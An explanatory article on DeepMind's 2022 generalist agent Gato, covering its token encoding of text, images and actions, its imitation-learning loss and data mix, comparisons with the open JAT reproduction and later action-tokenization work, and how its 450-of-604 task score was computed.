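# DeepMind's Gato and the 2022 dispute over generalist agents

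## What Gato was and why DeepMind built it

Gato is a neural network that can perform many kinds of tasks. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, announced it on 12 May 2022. It is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with 1.18 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Reed, Zolna, Parisotto and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained it on 604 tasks. It could play Atari video games, steer simulated bodies, stack blocks with a real robot arm, caption images and chat, using the same weights for every task.

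DeepMind described Gato as a "multi-modal, multi-task, multi-embodiment generalist policy" in a web post that accompanied its paper *A Generalist Agent* (2022). A modality is a kind of data, such as text or images, and an embodiment is a body that the network controls, such as a robot arm. Gato uses its context to determine whether to output words, a button press, or the turning force for a robot's joint. A session often starts with a prompt, such as a recording of the task done well. The network then receives the first observation and produces an action, the simulator or robot carries it out and returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

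### Terms, with Gato as the example

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to its next action. In Gato, the network is the policy. For example, it takes in an Atari screen and outputs a button press. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) formally defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions, given the interaction so far and the task. Including the task explicitly in this definition allows one policy to handle many tasks. Gato, however, receives no task number and has to infer the task from the prompt and its observations.

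A token is one item from a fixed list of numbered symbols, and a transformer of this kind predicts the next token from the tokens before it. In a language model, tokens stand for pieces of words. Gato also turns sensor readings and actions into tokens, so a button press in Breakout becomes a number in the same sequence as an English sentence. It turns image patches into vectors that take places in that sequence too. Its context window, the number of tokens it can take into account at once, is 1,024, so the start of a long game soon falls outside it.

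Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error on a reward signal, such as the score in an Atari game. Gato learned by behaviour cloning instead, which is supervised learning on recorded actions: given a recording up to some moment, the network has to predict what the recorded agent did next, and no reward enters into it. The specialised agent whose recordings Gato copied on a task is the expert for that task, and it also supplies the yardstick. The expert-normalised score is

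100 × (agent's score − random policy's score) / (expert's score − random policy's score)

so a random policy gets 0% and the expert 100%. If random button presses earn 200 points in some game and the expert earns 2,200, an agent with 1,200 points has a score of 50%. DeepMind's headline count, about 450 of the 604 tasks at more than half the expert's score, uses this scale.

Tasks fall into domains, families that share a simulator or a format. Atari is one, and DM Lab, a collection of first-person 3D mazes and puzzles, is another. A specialist trains on one task or domain and a generalist trains on many at once, so Gato is a generalist by this definition regardless of how well it performs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* uses a stricter definition, in which a generalist agent should acquire reusable knowledge of objects, physical dynamics and the consequences of actions,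 and adapt it to whatever task it faces. Much of the later disagreement about Gato arose because people used the word in these two different senses.

Pretraining is the initial training on broad data, which for Gato came from all those domains together. Fine-tuning is brief further training on a few examples of one task. Transfer is the effect that training on some tasks has on learning another, positive if it helps and negative if it hurts. To measure transfer, researchers need a held-out task, one whose data they keep out of pretraining. Reed and colleagues held out the Atari game Boxing.

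### One network per task

A network's architecture is how its parts are connected, and its weights are the values set by training. Before Gato, RL researchers had become good at reusing architectures across tasks but had mostly given up on sharing weights. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN), the 2015 system that made Atari a standard test, used the same architecture and settings for every game, but Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) pointed out in *Actor-Mimic* that each trained network could play only one. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that "the learning algorithm is general, but each solution is not".

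Retraining a network on a new game does not solve this problem, because the new training overwrites the old skill. *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) avoided the overwriting by freezing the trained network and adding a new one for each new game, with connections that let the new network use what the earlier ones had learned. This preserves every earlier skill, but the system grows with each game, and someone has to tell it which game it is playing.

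Researchers had also done plenty of work on shared networks, nearly all of it within a single domain. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, who built a smaller open-source model modeled on Gato, reviewed this literature in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) and found Gato to be the one notable exception.

### Why one network struggled with many games

Parisotto and colleagues tried the obvious experiment of running ordinary RL on several games at once, using a DQN and eight Atari games. The network played reasonably well on a few, such as Boxing and Enduro, but made little or no progress on others, such as Breakout and Pong.

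Hessel and colleagues attributed this kind of imbalance to the size of the rewards. An RL update grows with a game's returns (the summed future rewards), so a game that awards points by the thousand changes the shared weights more than one that awards them singly. The usual remedy was to clip every reward to between −1 and 1. DeepMind (2018) explained in a post about the work that clipping makes learning easier but also changes the goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points and eating a pellet earns 10, but after clipping they count the same, so the agent learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size.

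Hessel and colleagues' method, PopArt, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the returns for each game. The usual update scales with G − v, the gap between the return G and the network's estimate v. PopArt divides this gap by σ, the standard deviation for that game, so that each game affects the shared weights roughly equally. Whenever the statistics change, PopArt also adjusts the last layer of the value network so that its existing estimates stay the same.

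They tested PopArt on 57 Atari games with one policy that was never told which game it was playing. On a scale where a human player gets 100%, the median score with clipped rewards rose from 59.7% for the unmodified agent to 110.7% with PopArt. With unclipped rewards, the median was 0.3% for the unmodified agent and 107.0% with PopArt. The median doesn't show how the agent did on its weakest games, but a single set of weights for all 57 games existed four years before Gato. Gato covered a wider range of domains and learned in a different way.

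Reward size was only part of the problem. Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, argued that even related tasks can interfere with each other, because the weight changes that one task calls for act as noise on the others. Atari games are often unrelated. Rusu and colleagues noted that they differ in visuals, controls and strategy, and that Pong and Breakout, which both involve hitting a ball with a paddle, have playing fields at right angles to each other. When they pretrained a network on one Atari game and then retrained only its output layer on another, the median result was 21% of what a network trained from scratch achieved. Retraining all the layers raised it to 110%.

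Transfer could also help on one game and hurt on another in the same experiment. Parisotto and colleagues pretrained a network on 13 games and then trained it on new ones with RL. After three million frames of Breakout, it averaged 216 points, compared with 29 for a network with random initial weights. On Robotank, a first-person tank game unlike anything in the pretraining set, the pretrained network scored 23 points after ten million frames, and the randomly initialized one scored 34.

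Their pretrained network had learned by distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the behaviour of networks that are already trained. They first trained a separate DQN on each game, turned its estimates of each action's value into probabilities, and trained a single network to match the probabilities from all the games. They had found it difficult to match the values directly because their range differs so much between games. Probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, which largely removes the problem of reward size. In a test on eight games, the single network's average score ranged from 28% of its teacher's on Seaquest, where the teacher itself played poorly, to 288% on Atlantis.

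Emilio Parisotto later co-authored the Gato paper. Gato's training on control tasks is distillation in this broad sense, though Gato saw only the experts' actions and not their action probabilities. Copied actions carry no score, so eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man counts the same in training as winning a point in Pong, even though the games score them differently. Tasks still interfere with one another, however, and someone must first produce an expert for every task.

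### Why the attempt looked feasible in 2022

DeepMind's abstract for the Gato paper opens by crediting progress in large-scale language modelling. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic after reading a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Language modelling had moved from a separate network for each job to one network for many, while reinforcement learning had not. Gato extends prompting with examples to control tasks by including recorded demonstrations in its prompts.

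Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021, linked language models to action. It treats the record of a game as a sequence of observations, actions and rewards and trains a transformer to predict the next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. It also takes as input the total reward still to be collected, so a user can ask for a high score at run time. Gallouédec and colleagues point out that this is awkward because someone has to supply that target at every step. Gato doesn't use a target and instead learns to copy good play.

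The third influence was Sutton's (2019) *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued from the history of the field that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton wrote that researchers tend to treat their computing power as fixed and so build in human knowledge to improve results. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over slightly more than the length of a research project, general methods outperform that approach. Reed and colleagues cite the essay for the view that generic models tend to overtake specialised ones "eventually". The essay supports Gato less than it seems to, because it is about general *methods*, and a general method can produce a specialised model, as DQN did when it was trained separately on each Atari game. Whether one *model* should do everything is a separate question, and in 2022 the evidence for it came mainly from language.

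DeepMind also trained Gato from scratch. Google's RT-2, a robot system from 2023, instead started from a large model pretrained on images and text, which was then trained to output robot actions. Such systems are now called vision-language-action models. Gallouédec and colleagues note that Gato's approach yields a much smaller model, but one that has to learn vision, language and control together.

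### The hypothesis and the publication record

Reed and colleagues set out to test the hypothesis that an agent can be trained to be generally capable on a large number of tasks, and that it can adapt to even more with little extra data. They granted that no agent will excel at every imaginable control task, especially those far from its training data. They expected to build a generally capable agent by scaling up data, computing power and parameters, while steadily widening the range of training tasks and keeping performance on the old ones.

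The first part is harder to check than the claim about adaptation, because "generally capable" has no threshold and readers must judge it from a long table of scores. Adaptation can be measured by comparing the pretrained network on a held-out task with one trained from scratch on the same few examples. Testing the expectation about scale requires models of several sizes, and even then it remains a forecast about sizes that nobody has trained.

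This expectation is narrower than the scaling hypothesis, the view that known methods with more parameters, data and computing power are enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human cognitive abilities. For Gato, the scaling hypothesis would imply that a large enough version of the same network is an AGI. The paper's hypothesis concerns an agent for many tasks and does not extend to AGI, but within days Nando de Freitas, one of the paper's authors, extended it to AGI in a Twitter thread declaring that "the game is over".

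The paper first appeared as a preprint on the day of the announcement. Its final revision is dated 11 November 2022, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that had opened for submissions that March, published the paper the same month. On 5 July 2023 TMLR gave the paper its first Outstanding Certification. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, invited authors with such certifications to present, and the paper was on its 2024 poster programme. The programme lists the twenty authors in a different order, as Kay, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2024), *A Generalist Agent*.

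*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (October 2022), written by specialists in robotics and simulated agents, describes Gato as "the first big attempt" at a unified model for embodied agents, but adds that its results did not yet show the full benefit of sharing one framework. The remaining questions are what Gato's results showed in each experiment and whether they supported the claim that a larger version would amount to general intelligence.

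## How Gato worked: one stream of tokens, trained by imitation

A transformer takes in a sequence, so DeepMind had to put Atari games, robot arm data and English text into the same format to train one network on all of them. The encoding it chose also limited how much of a game, or of a robot's recent past, the network could take in at once.

### Encoding text, images and actions

Text is the easiest input to turn into tokens. SentencePiece, a widely used tool, splits it into common fragments called subwords. Gato uses 32,000 of them, numbered from 0 to 31,999.

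Gato cuts each image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, ordered left to right and top to bottom. It rescales the pixel values and passes each patch through a small convolutional network (a single ResNet block), without first converting it to integer tokens. The network produces a vector of 2,048 numbers. For a text token, Gato looks up a vector of the same length in a table, so from that point on the transformer processes patches and words the same way. Gato also adds one vector for the patch's row and another for its column. It measures row and column positions as fractions of the image's height and width, so the same position vectors work for images of any size.

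A button press is already a whole number, and Gato uses it unchanged as a token between 0 and 1,023. This range overlaps with the range for text, so button 3 and subword 3 share a number, and the network has to use the surrounding sequence to tell them apart.

Joint angles, speeds and motor forces are harder, because they vary continuously and differ widely in size. Gato first squeezes each reading x with the formula

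F(x) = sgn(x) · log(|x|μ + 1) / log(Mμ + 1), with μ = 100 and M = 256

where sgn(x) is the sign of x. A reading of 256 comes out as exactly 1, and Gato clips anything larger to 1. It then cuts the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to the bin's number, which keeps these tokens clear of the ones for text. DeepMind took the formula from WaveNet, its earlier generator of raw audio.

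Take x = 1. The numerator is log(101) = 4.615 and the denominator is log(25,601) = 10.150, so F(1) = 0.4547, or about 0.455. The bins start at −1 and each is 1/512 wide. (0.4547 + 1) × 512 = 744.8, so the reading falls into bin 744 and becomes token 32744. Other readings work out as follows:

| Reading x | F(x) | Bin | Token | Width of a bin at that reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 512 | 32512 | 0.0002 |
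| 0.01 | 0.068 | 546 | 32546 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.455 | 744 | 32744 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.681 | 860 | 32860 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.907 | 976 | 32976 | 2 |
| 256 | 1 | 1023 | 33023 | 5 |

The logarithm makes the bins narrow for small readings and wide for large ones, so the rounding error is at most about 2% of the reading, except very close to zero. If Gato had divided the range from −256 to 256 into 1,024 equal bins, each would be 0.5 wide, and joint angles of 0.1 and 0.4 would become the same token.

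Gato does not squeeze actions, because every environment in the training set already defines them between −1 and 1. A torque of 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32768. When the network outputs that token, Gato reverses the steps and recovers the torque to within 0.002. *A Generalist Agent* is slightly inconsistent about which observations are squeezed. In the main text, Gato squeezes only values outside the range from −1 to 1, but in the appendix it squeezes every continuous observation. The worked example above follows the appendix.

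Gato then puts the pieces in a fixed order. Within one time step the observation comes first (any text, then the image patches, then the numerical readings), followed by a separator token and then the action. If a step has k text tokens, m patches, n readings and A action tokens, an episode of T steps has

L = T(k + m + n + 1 + A)

tokens. Gato also marks each observation token with its place within the step, so that, for example, the third joint reading carries the same mark at every step.

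### What the network had to predict

At each position in the sequence, the network gives a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next, but only at some positions. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L(θ) = − Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) · log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

where θ stands for the network's weights, b runs over the sequences in a batch and l over the positions in a sequence. The mask m(b, l) is 1 if the token is text or a recorded action and 0 otherwise. If the network gave a recorded button press a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and at a probability of 0.9 it adds 0.11.

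If a step of a video game consists of 20 image patches, a separator and one button press, only the button press, one token in 22, counts toward the training loss. Gato therefore never has to predict the next screen, and the loss doesn't directly train it to learn what its actions will do to the game. A network might still learn some of this if it helps to predict the expert's moves. Reed and colleagues left the prediction of observations to future work and did not test what difference it would make.

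Gallouédec and colleagues tested whether training a model to predict observations as well as actions helps, using their open model Jack of All Trades (JAT). They trained it with a combined loss, κ · (observation loss) + (1 − κ) · (action loss), on six tasks, two each from Atari, the simulated robot arm of Meta-World and the simulated bodies of MuJoCo. With κ = 0, which is Gato's choice, the model reached 94.5% of the expert's score. With κ = 0.005 it reached 99.1%, but with κ = 0.5 the extra objective interfered and the score dropped. The gain was small, and the model was already close to its ceiling on these six tasks.

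Training by imitation has another weakness, which is that a network can do well on the loss by repeating the previous action. *Game-TARS* (2025) measured this in a game-playing agent from ByteDance. More than 90% of the actions in the agent's recordings repeat the one before, since players often hold a key down for many frames. When ByteDance weighted every action equally, the network predicted 59% of the recorded actions correctly, but only 12% on steps where the action changed. ByteDance then halved an action's weight in the loss with each repetition. Overall accuracy fell to 47%, but accuracy on the changes rose to 39%, and success on combat tasks rose from 14.5% to 22.2%. Gato's loss also weights every recorded action equally, but most of Gato's recordings came from RL agents rather than people, so the problem may have been larger or smaller.

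### The training data

DeepMind trained Gato on 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text and images, which it counted together as 604 tasks. The control data comprised 63 million episodes. The paper's table lists their total as 1.5 trillion tokens, though its rows add up to about 1.6 trillion. On average, control tasks made up 85.3% of each training batch, and text and image data made up the other 14.7%. MassiveText, a collection of web pages, books, news and code, accounted for 6.7% of each batch, web pages with their images for 4%, and six sets of captioned images and questions about images for the rest.

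Training ran for 1 million steps. Each step used a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the network processed

1,000,000 × 512 × 1,024 ≈ 524 billion tokens

in about four days, on a 16 × 16 slice of Google's TPU v3 chips. That is about a third of the control data alone. The network did not go through a third of every dataset, however, because DeepMind sampled the domains roughly evenly and then raised the share of some datasets by hand. Multiplying each dataset's share of the batch by 524 billion gives a rough idea of how often the network saw it. (The estimate ignores the filtering described below.)

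| Dataset | Tokens available | Share of batch | Tokens drawn in training | Times through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM Control Suite, large random changes to the body | 791 billion | 3.04% | 16 billion | 0.02 |
| DM Lab | 194 billion | 9.35% | 49 billion | 0.25 |
| BabyAI | 22.8 billion | 9.06% | 47 billion | 2 |
| Meta-World | 3.39 billion | 8.96% | 47 billion | 14 |
| Atari, 51 standard games | 1.26 billion | 9.5% | 50 billion | 40 |
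| Atari, 28 further games | 0.57 billion | 10.0% | 52 billion | 93 |

About half of the control tokens came from a single dataset, in which the DM Control Suite's simulated bodies have randomly altered sizes, joints and stiffness. Gato trained on around 2% of that dataset, but went through the Atari recordings dozens of times. The headline figure of 1.5 trillion tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much data shaped the network. DeepMind chose the balance between domains.

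DeepMind had recorded the experts, mostly RL agents, while they were still learning, so the recordings contained a good deal of poor play. It found that Gato did better when it trained only on episodes with at least 80% of the expert return for the task. The expert return is the highest average over any W episodes in a row,

expert return = max over j of (R_j + R_{j+1} + … + R_{j+W−1}) / W

where R_i is the total reward of episode i. If an expert's best stretch on some Atari game averaged 2,200 points, Gato trained on the episodes with 1,760 points or more. The window W is a tenth of the task's episodes or 1,000 episodes. The text of *A Generalist Agent* describes 1,000 as the minimum, while the formula beside it makes 1,000 the maximum. Rewards never enter Gato's loss, but through this filter they do affect which behaviour it copies.

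An episode usually contains far more than 1,024 tokens, so DeepMind cut random 1,024-token stretches from it. For captions and questions about images, it sampled five image-text pairs at a time and joined them into one sequence.

### Running the network, and why it needs a prompt

Gato starts a task with a prompt, which by default is the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration of that task. It then alternates between observing and acting. The network generates each action one token at a time, so an action with six joint torques takes six passes through the network. The environment's specification sets the number of tokens in each action.

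A 1,024-token prompt fills the context window, so the demonstration starts to drop out as soon as play begins. To retain more of it, DeepMind used Transformer-XL memory during play, though not in training. This memory stores the network's internal results for earlier tokens so the network can use them when processing later ones.

Gato needs the prompt because some tasks look the same at the start. Meta-World's tasks all use the same simulated arm, observation format and kind of action, and nothing in the input names the task. Without a prompt, the network may start on the wrong task and continue with it. *A Generalist Agent* calls this "self-delusion", a term from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report that four of Gato's authors co-wrote.

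Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time, and a model learns from recordings that do not include what the expert knew. Asked to predict the first move, the model correctly gives each box a probability of ½. After the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts that the prize is there, since the expert never errs.

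Now let the model choose. It picks a box at random, say box 1, and its own choice goes into the sequence exactly where the expert's choice used to be. The model then gives a probability of 1 to finding the prize in box 1, when the true probability is still ½. It has treated its own coin flip as evidence from someone who knew the answer. In symbols, let θ be the position of the prize, a the action and o what the box turns out to contain. The model updates with

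P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

and the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an informed expert would choose a, should not be there when the model made the choice itself. The correct update leaves it out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an action that the agent imposed, as opposed to one that it observed.

For Gato, θ is the task. If the network's first sampled movement happens to move the arm towards a drawer, the sequence so far looks like the start of a recording of an expert opening the drawer. The most probable continuation is then to open it, even if the task was to close a window. A demonstration at the start identifies the task before the network acts. Ortega and colleagues point out that a sufficiently detailed observation can also identify the task. An Atari screen shows which game is running, so the problem hardly arises there.

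To teach the network to use prompts, DeepMind put one in front of 25% of the training sequences. Each prompt came from another episode by the same expert on the same task. Half came from the end of the episode, which often shows the completed goal, and half came from random points in it.

It is less clear how much the prompts helped. In DeepMind's preliminary tests, prompts with different structures gave very similar results. On new environments, using a prompt was not significantly better than using none, which Reed and colleagues attributed to the short context window. So Gato's prompt mostly works as a label that selects one of the tasks the network already knows. GPT-3's prompts could also teach it a new task without further training, but there is no evidence that Gato's could.

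Gallouédec and colleagues left out the demonstration. On ten Meta-World tasks they compared separate networks for each task, a single network with no hint about the task, and a single network that received the reward at each step. Even the network with no hint reached 97.6% of the expert's score, averaged over the middle half of the results. But that average discards the worst results, and the plain average showed a wider gap because the network often failed on the few tasks it could not tell apart. Their full model received rewards but still scored zero on some Meta-World tasks, such as basketball, and they suspect it was confusing tasks. A reward is also a weak hint for a task like basketball, since it gives the network little information until the network starts to succeed.

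### What fits into 1,024 tokens

The appendix to *A Generalist Agent* gives the example of an 80 × 64 pixel image, which yields 5 × 4 = 20 patches. With a separator and one button press, a step takes 22 tokens, so a 1,024-token sequence holds 46 complete steps.

The context window holds much less of the robot arm's recent history. The arm has two cameras with 128 × 128 pixels each, which produce 64 patches per camera, or 128 per step. Eight steps of images alone would use up all 1,024 tokens, and the joint readings, separators and actions also take up tokens, so fewer than eight steps fit. The arm takes 20 steps a second, so the window covers less than 0.4 seconds of a 20-second episode. On the real robot, DeepMind shortened the context even further to keep up with the arm.

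A network with such a short context window has no record of where it put something a minute ago or whether it has already tried a door. It also cannot process a whole demonstration. Reed and colleagues list context length among Gato's limitations and attribute it mainly to self-attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each token to all the others. The computation this requires grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a window ten times as long needs about a hundred times the computation.

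Later game agents have used both long and short contexts. Game-TARS normally works with 32,000 tokens, and its training included sequences of up to 128,000. When a step drops out of its window, the agent deletes the image and keeps only the short thoughts it wrote, which lets it retain the gist of more than 2,000 steps. *Cortex* (2026), on a compact agent for the shooter game Quake, notes that NitroGen, a general game player, trains with a single frame as context, while another called P2P uses 200. A single frame is enough for many fast games, where most of what matters is on the screen.

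### Jack of All Trades, an open reproduction

JAT is the closest thing to an independent check on Gato's method, because DeepMind did not release Gato, while Gallouédec and colleagues published JAT's data, experts, code and trained model. They trained JAT by behaviour cloning on 157 control tasks, along with text, captions and questions about images. JAT is less than a sixth of Gato's size, and training took about nine days on eight V100 graphics chips.

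JAT differs from Gato mainly in its encoding. Gato uses one token for every joint reading and one place in the sequence for every image patch. JAT compresses the whole observation, whatever its type, into one vector and the action into another, so every step takes two places. It also adds the latest reward to the observation. With 512 places, JAT can look back 256 steps. The JAT paper puts this at 19 times as far back as Gato can look on Atari and more than 25 times on Meta-World. A factor of 19 would leave Gato with 13 or 14 steps of Atari, far fewer than the 46 in the example above, which uses a small image.

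The compression makes errors on different kinds of output harder to combine. Gato's outputs are all tokens from one list, so its errors on text, buttons and torques are in the same unit. JAT predicts continuous actions directly as numbers and measures the squared error, which needs rescaling before it counts for much beside the other errors. Gallouédec and colleagues set the weights by judgement, at 50 for Meta-World and mostly 10 for MuJoCo, and expect a more systematic method to do better.

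| Domain | Tasks in JAT | JAT, average of the middle half | JAT, plain average | Gato, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 | 14.1% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| BabyAI | 39 | 99.0% | 86.2% | 93.2% |
| Meta-World | 50 | 65.5% | 62.8% | 87.0% |
| MuJoCo | 11 | 84.8% | 73.6% | not in its training set |

All scores are percentages of the expert's score. Gallouédec and colleagues ask readers to treat the comparison with great caution. They had no access to DeepMind's experts, so they normalised Gato's scores using their own experts. They also estimated the scores of the random policies. They used 39 BabyAI levels, compared with Gato's 46, and think the seven missing ones were probably easy.

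JAT's plain average on Atari nearly matches Gato's, although JAT has a much smaller network and a very different encoding, so splitting images into many tokens was probably not essential to Gato's performance there. JAT's average over the middle half of its scores is far lower because a few games pull the plain average up. It reached 92% of the expert's score on Boxing and 1% on Breakout, where it averaged 9 points and the expert 703. JAT did clearly worse than Gato on Meta-World, but the comparison cannot show whether the encoding, the missing demonstrations or the smaller network was responsible.

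JAT generates poor text. Given the words "My favorite book is", it continued with "a book by the author of the book". The JAT paper did not present language as a strength, and the model and its training budget were tiny by the standards of language models.

### Later ways of writing down an action

Gato encodes all actions with one shared set of tokens, but a token's meaning varies by domain. Token 32768 can be the torque at a simulated knee or the speed of a robot's gripper along one axis. The network has to learn these meanings separately for every body, and someone has to define the actions for every new environment. *Game-TARS* criticizes Gato for this, describing its action space as heterogeneous and in need of "domain-specific tokenization".

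ByteDance's alternative is to have the agent use a keyboard and mouse, as a person does. Its three basic operations are moving the mouse by a given distance, clicking a mouse button, and pressing one or more keys. The agent then needs no new definitions to use any program that a person can operate this way, and recordings from hundreds of games can share a single format.

In Game-TARS's Minecraft experiments, with fewer than 10 billion tokens of training data, the keyboard-and-mouse agent did worse than an agent with higher-level screen actions such as clicking on a named target. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised the keyboard-and-mouse agent's success rate from 42% to 65%, and adding image-and-text data and recordings of agents doing other kinds of computer work raised it to 72%. Gato's designers had hoped for this kind of benefit from mixing domains. But Game-TARS differs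 from Gato in much more than its interface. It started from a model already pretrained on images and text, then trained on over 500 billion more tokens, roughly as many as Gato processed in total.

Even when games share a keyboard, the same key can do different things in each. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a different game can change what an action does as well as how the screen looks. ByteDance's network, for example, kept pressing the space bar to jump in games whose instructions assigned jumping to the up arrow. To correct this, ByteDance randomly swapped keys in the training recordings and described the new assignment in the prompt, so that the network had to use the prompt to determine which key did what. These written descriptions serve some of the same purpose as Gato's demonstrations.

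Researchers are still adjusting the interface. *Player-1* (2026) adds relative pointer movements, held keys, and simultaneous inputs to the usual computer-use actions. In a small case study in *GameWorld* (2026), one model plays the same Mario game twice, once with raw keyboard and mouse actions and once with higher-level commands, and the two runs diverge. *NitroGen* (2026) took its actions from videos of more than 1,000 games. As *Cortex* explains, these videos show the player's controller on screen, so software can read which buttons the player pressed. On games it had not trained on, NitroGen's success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch.

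Robot policies still use Gato's approach of dividing the range of each number into bins. *OAT* (2026) describes it as the most common method for turning robot actions into tokens, and Google's RT-2 also used it. It is simple, and every token decodes into a valid movement. But modern robot policies tend to predict many future steps at a time. With one token per number, 32 steps of a seven-number action need 224 tokens, which the network has to produce one after another. That slows both training and control.

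Several replacements compress the chunk first. *BiCAT* (2026) describes one called FAST, which represents a movement as a mix of slow and fast oscillations, much as image compression does, and then merges frequent combinations into single tokens. FAST's sequences are shorter, but they vary in length and sometimes can't be decoded into a valid action. Other methods learn the tokens by training a separate network. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) compared 22 of these learned schemes and still treats how to design a good one as an open question. Its results suggest that accurate reconstruction of the movement is not enough, and that the policy must also be able to predict the tokens and tolerate its own prediction errors.

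Sharing a token list also does not stop tasks from interfering with each other. *OmniActor* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained one model on data from both computer screens and robot arms, with robot actions divided into equal bins between −1 and 1, as in Gato. Simply mixing the two kinds of data made the model worse. The weight changes each kind of data produced broadly agreed in the layers near the input but agreed much less in the layers near the output. When screens and robots shared the early layers but had separate later layers, the model outperformed versions trained on only one kind of data. This design requires someone to specify whether the input comes from a screen or a robot, whereas Gato used the same weights for every task and had to infer which task it was doing.

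## What the score on 604 tasks measured

DeepMind summarised Gato's control results by reporting that, on more than 450 of 604 tasks, it got at least halfway from random play to the expert's score. Some press accounts misreported this, including Malay Mail (2022), which wrote that Gato "could out-perform human experts in 450 of these tasks". The experts were other programs, mostly RL agents, and Gato did not have to outperform them for a task to count. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reported the figure correctly, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks DeepMind counted and how good the experts were.

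### How a task got its score

DeepMind ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task, by default starting each run with a demonstration prompt. It then averaged the results and converted the average to the expert-normalised scale. If random play earns 200 points in a game and the expert earns 800, an average of 500 is 62.5% of the expert's score but puts Gato at 50% on the scale, because the 200 points for random play are first subtracted from both scores.

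Half of the expert's score is a fairly low bar for a network that learns by copying. DeepMind's filter kept only recordings with at least 80% of the expert return, which in this example means 640 points, or 73% on the scale. A perfect copy of even the weakest recordings would score well above 50%, so a score below that means the network played much worse in the live game than the recordings it learned from.

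*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues at Apple, 2024) helps explain what goes wrong. It describes GEA, an agent built from a model already pretrained on images and text. Szot and colleagues point out that an imitator's small errors lead it into situations the expert never encountered, where it has nothing to copy and makes more errors. Recordings of successful episodes rarely show how to recover. They first trained GEA by imitation, as DeepMind had trained Gato, then added RL in simulators for some tasks, a stage Gato did not have. After RL, the success rate rose from 60.5% to 82.5% on a task where a mobile robot picks up objects in a house, and from 15.5% to 50.0% on a household planning task. The average on tasks without RL barely changed.

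Averaging over 50 runs also leaves some noise in each task's score. If Gato succeeds half the time on a task scored only as success or failure, the standard error of its average is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. A task near the line could easily land on the other side if the test were repeated. Over several hundred tasks these errors would mostly cancel, so the total of 450 is much more reliable than the result for any one task near the line.

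Gato had already trained on recordings of all of these tasks, though a run might start from a new position or, in some domains, a new layout. DeepMind separately tested Gato on held-out tasks, but only four of them.

### Which tasks DeepMind counted

Eight of the 604 tasks are text and image datasets, which cannot have an expert-normalised score because they have no expert or random policy. Another is block stacking with the real robot arm, which DeepMind tested in a separate experiment. That leaves 595 simulated control tasks. Dividing 450 by 604 gives 74.5%, which slightly understates Gato's result, since 450 out of 595 is 75.6%.

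It is less clear what counts as a "task", and a different way of counting would have changed the headline number for the same network. Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, counts as one task, although its puzzles vary. The DM Control Suite counts as 110 because DeepMind included its simulated bodies in four versions: one in which Gato receives joint readings (30 tasks), one in which it receives images (28), and two with randomly altered bodies (26 each). Modular RL's 38 tasks are three simulated bodies (a walker, a hopper and a humanoid) with different combinations of limbs removed. DM Lab supplies 254. These three domains account for 402 of the 596 control tasks, about two thirds.

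### Scores by domain

The November 2022 journal version of *A Generalist Agent* includes a table of Gato's average score in each domain. The May 2022 version instead had a chart with coloured bands showing how many tasks in each domain cleared each threshold, so people arguing about Gato that month could see that DM Lab had many tasks but could not look up an average for Atari. The table below gives all twelve averages, along with the number of tasks and the source of the recordings. IMPALA, MPO, CRR, Muesli, D4PG and R2D2 are all RL methods.

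| Domain | Tasks | Gato's average score | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 46 | 93.2% | Built-in bot with extra information |
| DM Lab | 254 | 91.4% | One IMPALA agent, trained on 18 levels |
| Meta-World | 45 | 87.0% | MPO agent with access to the simulator's state |
| DM Manipulation Playground | 4 | 83.8% | CRR agent trained on human demonstrations |
| Sokoban | 1 | 68.0% | Muesli agent |
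| DM Control Suite, joint readings | 30 | 63.6% | D4PG agent |
| Modular RL | 38 | 62.9% | A separate D4PG agent for each body |
| Procgen | 16 | 60.8% | R2D2 agent trained on each game |
| Block stacking, simulated | 1 | 58.0% | Best general stacking agent from earlier work |
| Atari, further games | 28 | 57.8% | Muesli agent trained on each game |
| Atari, 51 standard games | 51 | 30.9% | Muesli agent trained on each game |
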